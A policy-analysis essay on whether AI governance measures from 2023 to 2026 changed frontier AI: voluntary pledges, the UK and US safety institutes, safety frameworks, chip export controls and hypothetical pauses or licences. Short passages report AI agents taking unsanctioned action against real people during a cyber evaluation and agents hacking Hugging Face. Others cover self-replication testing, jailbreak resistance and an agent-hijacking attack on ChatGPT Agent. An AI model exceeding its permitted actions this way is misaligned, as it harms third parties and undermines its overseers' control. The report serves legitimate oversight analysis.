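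A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how well companies kept their promises. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that after a year most companies were technically meeting most promises, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger listed in the pledge. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

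OpenAI, the top scorer, rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

### Why a score is not an effect

None of these scores measures what the pledge changed. A company that had tested its models for years would get the same points as one that started because of the White House. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the pledge. Wang and colleagues used an automated search for relevant company actions since the beginning of 2023, so some of the actions they credited may also predate the pledge.

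The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the next eight, which signed two months later, scored about 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so the extra two months probably explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Companies that disclose more for other reasons, such as pleasing customers, would also score higher without being any safer.

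To isolate the effect of signing, researchers could use difference-in-differences again, comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed. Suppose a signatory's score rose from 16 to 22 out of 30, while a similar non-signatory's rose from 10 to 14. The signatory would end with 73%, but the estimated effect of signing would be only (22 − 16) − (14 − 10) = 2 points.

Comparable companies that did not sign are hard to find. FedScoop noted that Elon Musk's company xAI had not publicly signed, but xAI launched in the same month as the pledge, so it has no earlier record to compare. It might also have copied the signatories' practices, which would hide part of the pledge's effect.

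Another approach would be to compare practices within one company. The pledge covered marking AI-generated sound and images but not text. If a company began marking text at the same time, it probably had reasons besides the pledge. Google's watermarking of Gemini text fits this pattern, and the EU's labelling rule may have been one of those reasons.

Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, a summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reached a similarly uncertain conclusion in 2024. Companies were doing more testing and watermarking, but they might have done so without the pledge. The pledge's most plausible effects are modest. Google and Salesforce published updates on how they were meeting it, which they could hardly have done if it didn't exist. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry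 safety body, in the same month that they promised to create or join one, though they may have been planning it already.

The second promise, to share information with governments, was of little use until governments had people who could examine what they received. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing non-public information with a government, both through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

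### Britain's institute

The British institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is the larger of the two. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing projects worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

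By February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the UK AI Safety Institute had begun testing advanced models before their release. In November and December that year, it and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Companies gave the institute this access voluntarily.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. But some safeguards had become much stronger. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as the other. The institute's advice may have contributed to these improvements, but the companies also had their own security teams.

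Most of the evidence that the testing led to specific fixes comes from the companies. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said the same month that an attack discovered by the government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. These accounts are specific enough to be good evidence, although both companies benefit from appearing cooperative. The changes they describe were to protections around finished models, and neither company said the tests had changed how it trained the next one.

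*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective" and cites the responsible department's annual report for its figure of dozens of vulnerabilities found before release. That figure does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were, how many the companies fixed, or how many the companies would have found without the institute. None of these accounts describes a company postponing a release because of the institute's results.

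Testing also carries risks. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its routine cyber evaluations. It tightened the security of its tests afterwards.

The institute's dependence on goodwill became obvious that September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until the US government had examined them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, its second unsubmitted model in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

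The US government reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. They note that Britain would need legislation to compel access. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but an American company might then face conflicting demands from the two governments.

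The British institute, founded in 2023, was still informing the prime minister in late 2026. It warned Andy Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham quoted from the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called for a G20 agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

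Members of Parliament were less sure that the voluntary system was enough. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether companies' promises were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also objected that Matt Clifford, who had helped design the original taskforce, was taking a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency.

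### The American institute

The Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute's first year, a small fraction of what Britain was spending. In August 2024, 13 months after the White House pledge, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

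In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness, but the testing agreements continued.

In one unusually clear case, the American testers found two new security flaws in July 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that lets a model use a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

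Government testers found the flaws first, and OpenAI fixed them immediately, though it might have found them later itself. The case is better evidence about the use of AI than about its development, because OpenAI repaired a product and did not retrain or withdraw a frontier model.

By late 2026, officials outside the institute were also making decisions about testing. The White House wanted to see every new frontier model first, and its request to keep models from Britain came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan. The American government had gained influence over when others could test a model, although companies' cooperation with federal testers remained formally voluntary.

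### Where company safety frameworks came from

In a safety framework, a company writes down which dangerous abilities it will test future models for and which safeguards it will require if a model has them. A plan to hold back a model until it is safe enough could affect development more than a watermark or a bug bounty.

Six companies published safety policies in October 2023 at the British government's request before the Bletchley summit. Britain's own list of good practices began with "responsible capability scaling", which is essentially the idea behind such policies. The testing group now called METR was already promoting the idea, and Anthropic had published the first full policy of this kind in September. OpenAI followed with its own in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

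At the AI summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before Paris, and xAI, which had not joined the White House pledge, published a draft. Several signatories missed the deadline. The timing is better evidence that a pledge had an effect than anything in the White House scores, because the companies had promised a specific document by a set date.

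California then required the largest frontier developers to publish their frameworks. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Legislators noted in the law that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among some developers, but that their reporting was inconsistent. The EU's code of practice has a similar requirement, but developers send the document to the Commission.

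| Link in the chain | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| British request to the policies published in October 2023 | Documented | The companies published them in response |
| British request to Anthropic's first framework | Inferred, and doubtful | Anthropic's policy appeared before the October publications, and METR was already promoting the idea |
| Bletchley to the Seoul promise | Partly documented | Governments agreed at Bletchley to meet again; the influence on the promise itself is inferred |
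| Seoul promise to the frameworks of early 2025 | Promise documented, effect inferred | Several companies published just before the deadline |
| Company frameworks to California's law | Documented | Legislators referred to the existing practice |
| Bletchley to California's law | Inferred | It depends on the earlier links, and legislators had other sources |

The change from voluntary commitments to law matters because a company can rewrite a voluntary framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under SB 53 a developer can still revise its framework, but it must publish the changes and its reasons for them, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework.

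## Whether chip export controls changed the course of AI

The American chip controls of October 2022 restricted the training of frontier models more than any other measure of the period, though only in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) directed them at China's military and surveillance, and officials were not trying to slow AI everywhere. The controls could therefore succeed by holding China back, without delaying the world's most capable models.

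### Limits on chips and chipmaking tools

A chip needed a licence for China if it reached two limits at once:

- its processing score, meaning trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It needed a licence because of that score and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, which is exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results. Officials included interconnect speed because they hoped to restrict data-centre chips without restricting those in games consoles, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access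 to the Future of AI*.

The rule also covered foreign-made chips produced with American software or technology, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by designing a chip at home and having it made in Taiwan. Civilian buyers faced the same presumption of refusal as the army because a narrower ban had failed. In 2015 the US government barred Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university kept buying them through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them.

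The rule restricted chipmaking equipment for Chinese plants that produced processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means a more advanced chip), working memory of 18 nanometres or better, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. It also restricted components that Chinese companies would need to build such equipment themselves.

After Nvidia disclosed in September 2022 that it could no longer freely sell its best chips to China, critics said its lost sales would pay for the growth of Chinese rivals. CSIS found this reasoning sound but incomplete, arguing that the rivals could not make competitive chips without American design software and machines. Controls on equipment were supposed to answer the critics' objection, so the plan depended on China not getting the machines.

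### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia expected to sell about $400 million of the affected chips to China in one quarter, according to Fortune (2023). By early November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reported Nvidia's statement that the chip met the government's "clear test". Nvidia later slowed its next chip, the H100, in the same way and called the result the H800.

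The Commerce Department closed this gap on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* explains that the revised rule dropped interconnect speed as a criterion. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. A score of 1,600 was also enough if the chip's "performance density" was at least 5.92, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*. Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

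The density limit was meant to stop buyers from linking many small chips together. A chip with a score of 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 2,400 ÷ 300 = 8, so it needs a licence even though its score is half the main limit. Without the density limit, a company could have bought two of these chips in place of one A100.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Interconnect speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 limits? | Under the 2023 limits? |
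|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,400 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 revision. The chip had a low processing score and a large area, which kept its density below 3, and it had plenty of fast memory, which neither limit covered. It was poor for training models but good for running finished ones. The US government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

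The revised rule also required licences for controlled chips sold to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, so that they could not buy through foreign branches.

### What Buchanan would do differently

Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser who worked on the controls, told ChinaTalk that their basic idea had held up well. He mainly regretted not using the 2023 density measure in 2022, restricting high-bandwidth memory sooner, or being more aggressive about chipmaking equipment. He also wished the government had strengthened enforcement.

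On the density measure, officials' delay is easier to criticise than their original mistake. Those drafting the 2022 rule might reasonably have failed to predict how Nvidia would respond. But they knew about the A800 within about a month of the rule and took another eleven months to restrict it. In the meantime, Chinese companies could legally buy A800s and then H800s, whose processors were as fast as those of the banned versions.

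High-bandwidth memory is stacks of memory chips placed beside a processor to feed it data quickly. Without it, a fast AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The Commerce Department restricted sales of this memory to China only in December 2024, more than two years after the first controls. Earlier restrictions would probably have mattered, since memory now appears to be one of the tightest limits on Chinese production of AI chips.

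Buchanan mentioned the option of banning nearly all equipment sales to China by applying American law to foreign-made machines. The Biden administration instead negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, whose own restrictions began only in mid-2023. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, said that equipment exports doubled after the controls took effect, and described cases where the US government had listed one of a company's plants but not the one across the street. A blanket ban might have prevented this, but it would have imposed American law on close allies whose companies stood to lose the sales.

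### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's computing power differ mainly in what they count. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Their share had fallen over time, while the share owned by the five largest American cloud and internet companies had risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. An earlier Epoch AI dataset, cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), gave China about 15% and the United States about 70%. That dataset counted capacity differently, so China's share did not necessarily drop from 15% to 5%.

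Counting only the chips that Chinese companies own leaves out much of the computing power they use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented and smuggled chips, and estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, about an eighth of the world total. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It attributes most of the total to domestic companies and remote access through the cloud, and smaller but significant amounts to legal foreign purchases and smuggling.

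Renting is the hardest part to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* concludes that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China's computing power. Cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so nobody outside the companies can narrow the range much.

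The controls were also hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they assume somebody can check who ends up using a chip, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a banned buyer from renting an equivalent. The rules provided no means of doing any of this. The limits on chip production had a similar weakness. In October 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei.

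Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking equipment. CSIS reported in October 2022 that they were already buying it far faster than their normal needs would explain, because they expected tighter controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security defends bringing in the first rule quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire important machines and parts. The later doubling of equipment exports suggests that the equipment controls were looser than the plan required. It does not mean that China doubled its capacity to make advanced chips, since machines for older kinds of chip were still legal to sell.

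China's domestic chipmaking has had mixed results. On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes the launch as Huawei's return to a business that American controls had effectively shut it out of. However, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip before October 2022, so the phone does not prove that the controls spurred the advance. AI chips also require production on a much larger scale and better memory than phones do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei could still make more chips every year while its output fell relative to Nvidia's.

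### DeepSeek's evidence

Both sides cite DeepSeek's models more than any other example. The company trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), written by DeepSeek's engineers, explains how they dealt with the H800's slower connections between chips, which carried 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

Developers often train a large model by splitting each calculation among several chips, which must then exchange partial results at every step. DeepSeek avoided this method during training because the H800's connections made it inefficient. Its engineers relied more on dividing the model by layers, so that each group of chips handled one stage and passed its output to the next. They also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate and send data at the same time, and gave each server eight network cards to improve its links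 to other servers.

The American rules therefore affected how DeepSeek built its model, but only by requiring extra engineering work, which the company managed to do. V3 does not show that the 2023 limits failed, because DeepSeek used a chip that the 2022 limits had allowed. If Buchanan's preferred measure had been in force from the start, the company would have had to get chips another way, such as by smuggling them, renting them, or using the roughly 10,000 A100s that its parent company had acquired before the controls.

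A cluster of about 2,000 chips is also small by the standards of the largest American companies. It was enough for the final training of one efficient model, but a developer needs many more chips to test ideas beforehand and serve millions of users afterwards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. His statement is good evidence that the controls hurt the company, because he had little to gain by making it up.

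### The gap between American and Chinese models

China's lag has been fairly short. Epoch AI found that American companies developed every model at the frontier of its capability index from 2023 on, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese companies now lead in models with public weights, and the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

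Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7%, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the first figure is given in percent and the earlier ones in percentage points.

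The two sources can disagree because a difference in scores is not the same as a delay. Suppose an American model scores 70 on a test and a Chinese one 50, and two years later their successors score 97 and 95. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 2, but mostly because the test has become too easy. The Chinese developer could still be seven months behind. A constant delay can also mean a growing difference in ability if progress speeds up. At 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month delay equals a gap of 3.5 points, and at 14 points a year it equals a gap of about 8.

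Epoch AI's measure is the better guide to whether China has caught up. Neither source shows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

### Two accounts of China without the controls

Supporters of the controls think China would by now be level with the United States, or ahead, if its companies had been free to buy the best chips. A rough calculation shows that this is possible. If the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a company seven months behind could catch up by using about 1.9 times as much compute (3^(7/12)). If it falls sixfold each year, the company would need about 2.8 times as much. Large Chinese internet companies might well have bought that many extra chips.

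However, this account does not explain why nobody else caught up. Companies in France, Britain and Japan could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, but none produced a model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index. American companies had other advantages, including money. According to The Next Web's report on the AI Index, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Those figures leave out Chinese state funding, but Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of the American lead in chips would have existed without export controls because American companies could pay for more of them.

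Critics think the controls backfired. *DeepSeek Shows the Limits of US Export Controls on AI Chips*, a Brookings article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues more moderately that the controls raised costs for Chinese developers, who adapted with efficient models and software. DeepSeek's engineering is consistent with both views.

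The state of Chinese chipmaking makes it hard to argue that the controls backfired by giving Huawei the customers and urgency it needed to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind, and Chinese companies still rent and smuggle American chips, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic ones were good enough. China's campaign for self-sufficiency also began years before October 2022, so it is unclear how much the controls added to it.

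The argument about efficiency also has a weakness. Every AI company wants to get more out of each chip, because chips are expensive. Some of DeepSeek's methods only made up for the H800's slow connections, a problem that a company with H100s would not have had. Other methods were more widely useful, but DeepSeek published them, so American companies with far more chips could use them too.

The controls most plausibly put China at a moderate disadvantage, probably of months rather than years. The claim that China would be ahead without them has little support. The controls may help Chinese chipmakers in the longer run, since a protected home market can take a decade to produce a strong competitor, but by late 2026 this had not happened in AI chips. The concern that lost Chinese sales would weaken American chip companies also lacks support so far. A 2024 CSIS study cited in *Mutually Assured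 Deregulation* found no harm to innovation across 30 firms.

### Looser and tighter rules in 2026

American policy has been too inconsistent for a clean test of the controls' effect. On 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming refusal for some chip sales to China and began deciding case by case, under conditions that included outside testing and sufficient supply for American buyers. Eligible chips included Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 and more memory, so the government was now willing to consider exports of a better chip than the H800 it had restricted in 2023.

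In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a worldwide system of chip licences. Some exporters apparently concluded that they no longer needed a licence to supply Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether such subsidiaries had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips this way. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies had applied all along.

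Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips abroad. Limits on shipments to China did not stop a Chinese company from training a model in a Malaysian data centre, because the company never received the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to prevent this, which took effect on 19 November.

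The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined processing score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, a little over a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's job between two linked sites.

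Operators that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. It is too recent to have affected the estimates of China's computing power or capability. Its success will depend partly on whether data centres can identify customers who rent through intermediaries.

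### The world's pace

The controls had no obvious effect on how fast the most capable models improved, because they did not limit the American companies building those models. Computing capacity and model capability both grew while the controls were in force. World AI computing capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI also found that the frontier of the capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer "reasoning" methods.

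Suppose an American company develops an AI model with a dangerous ability in January, and the controls delay a Chinese company from matching it from June to August. The controls give the United States two more months to prepare, even though they don't delay the danger's first appearance. Companies could use that time to fix software flaws, as those with private access to Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026.

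The controls might still have indirectly sped up or slowed down frontier AI development. Nvidia could not meet demand for its best chips in 2023, so some chips that would have gone to China probably went to American companies and helped them move faster. But weaker Chinese rivals may put less pressure on American companies to hurry. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases. Nobody has measured either effect, and there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

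*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that limits on chips may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of one it has already trained.

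## What a licence, a compute limit or a pause might have changed

In 2023, critics of the government response proposed three measures that would have restrained frontier development much more than anything governments adopted: a six-month pause on training the largest models, a licence to develop or release them, and a legal limit on training compute. No government tried any of these, so estimates of their effects have to rely on a model of how AI progresses and on a few loosely similar cases.

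### The pause letter

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit group, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

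More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of Stability AI, according to Fortune (2023). By September there were over 30,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory had paused, and Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom".

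The pause would have restricted very few companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that it did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. Even OpenAI might have had little to stop, since Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google was the company most likely to have lost time, because it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

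A government that wanted to enforce the pause would have needed a different definition of which models it covered. Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so rivals could not tell whether a planned model would be larger than GPT-4. The American government also had no clear legal power to order a halt.

Six months is too short for a company to build a large training cluster in another country. The greater fear was that foreign rivals would catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that stops and a follower six months behind. The follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. These figures assume a hypothetical future in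 which AI already does much of AI research, so they are not estimates for 2023. They do suggest that a six-month pause was riskier for one American company acting alone than for the United States as a whole, since OpenAI's domestic rivals had plenty of chips.

### A licence to train or to release

The licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 could have revoked the licence of a company that broke safety standards. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Anderljung, Barnhart and their co-authors, set out a fuller scheme: a process for setting safety standards, a duty to register and report advanced models, and ways to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option.

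A licence can apply at different stages. Mark and Scher consider licences to train a model, to publish its weights, and to offer access to it through the developer's servers. They point to nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, and to medicines, which regulators follow through several stages of testing.

The stage at which a company needs a licence determines whether the licence affects the use of AI or its development. Suppose each review takes three months. If the company needs permission only for release, customers get the model three months late, but the company can train the next one while it waits. If it needs permission to train, the third of three successive generations could start nine months late. The delay would be shorter if the company could apply for the next licence before finishing its current model.

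Either licence would have bound OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and perhaps a few others. In the United States it would have required a new law, and it would have been slow to start. Mark and Scher warn that an agency's procedures for writing rules may not keep pace with AI. For example, the Commerce Department's rule for regular reports from developers was still only a proposal a year after Biden's order. Even if Congress had passed a licensing law by the end of 2023, which was unlikely, the first licences would probably have come in 2025.

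On the evidence of 2023, a competent regulator would have approved GPT-4 and similar models, so a licence would more likely have had its early effect through the conditions attached to it. For example, an agency could have required companies to protect their model weights to a set standard and prove to inspectors that they had done so, which no company's voluntary commitment required. The main benefit might have come in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos showed serious hacking ability. An agency with a year or more of experience could have reviewed the model under known rules, instead of leaving officials to improvise with export law.

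Companies could have avoided a training licence by moving training abroad. A release licence would have been harder to avoid, because few companies would give up the American market. Neither licence would have stopped a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights.

### A limit on training compute

The pause letter quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. A government could have imposed such a limit by law, for example by banning training runs above 10^26 operations. That limit would not have constrained anyone in 2023, but it would have begun to as companies planned larger runs.

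Regulators could have enforced a compute limit through the owners of large data centres, since thousands of linked chips are hard to hide. But enforcement gets harder every year because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third. Together, these cut the cost of the same ability by a factor of about 3.9 each year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $1.7 million in 2026. To keep controlling models of that ability, inspectors would have to watch far more data centres, including small ones.

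Developers might also have shifted their efforts to a different kind of training. They first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical prediction errors after pretraining, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning. A limit that counted only pretraining would have left reinforcement learning unrestricted and given companies a reason to use it more.

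### Estimating the delay

A common way to estimate a delay is to track "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses twice as many operations and its algorithms get three times as much out of each one, its effective compute is six times as large.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast efficiency improves. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and fitted this equation:

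capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because the models in each family were trained with the same method. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

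Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. If algorithms account for 0.297 of that, extra compute accounts for the remaining 0.253, which implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year (e^(0.253/0.168)). Gan's model uses a similar growth rate, a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Effective compute normally grows 4.5 × 6 = 27-fold a year. Suppose a government stops the growth of training compute for half a year, while algorithms continue to improve at their usual rate. The delay is the growth lost, divided by the normal rate of growth:

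(0.5 × ln 4.5) ÷ (ln 4.5 + ln 6) ≈ 0.23 years, or about 2.7 months

So a six-month halt delays effective compute by less than half its own length. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| What happens during the six-month halt | Delay at the end of the halt |
|---|---|
| Compute stops growing; efficiency improves sixfold a year | 2.7 months |
| The same, but efficiency improves threefold a year | 3.5 months |
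| The same, but efficiency improves 50-fold a year | 1.7 months |
| Compute stops growing; efficiency improves at half its usual rate | 4.4 months |
| Neither compute nor efficiency improves | 6 months |

The table's range for efficiency is realistic. Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, mainly because the three Llama families gave different values of k. If efficiency did not improve, compute would be the only source of progress, and the delay would be the full six months.

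Research could slow down too, because researchers need chips to test ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute for experiments is the main limit on algorithmic progress. In their model, if the growth of a company's total research compute halves, AI's ability to do longer software tasks also grows half as fast, after some months of adjustment. A six-month limit on all research compute might therefore have had an effect between those in the first and last rows of the table. But the pause letter covered only the training of large models, so companies could have used the idle chips for experiments and perhaps found better algorithms sooner.

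Chips that companies stockpile during a halt reduce the delay afterwards. If companies kept buying chips at the usual rate, after six months they could start a training run about 2.1 times as large as their last one before the halt, as they could have without it. The 2.7 months in the first row of the table would then shrink towards zero once that run was complete. Companies would still have missed what they might have learned from a model of intermediate size.

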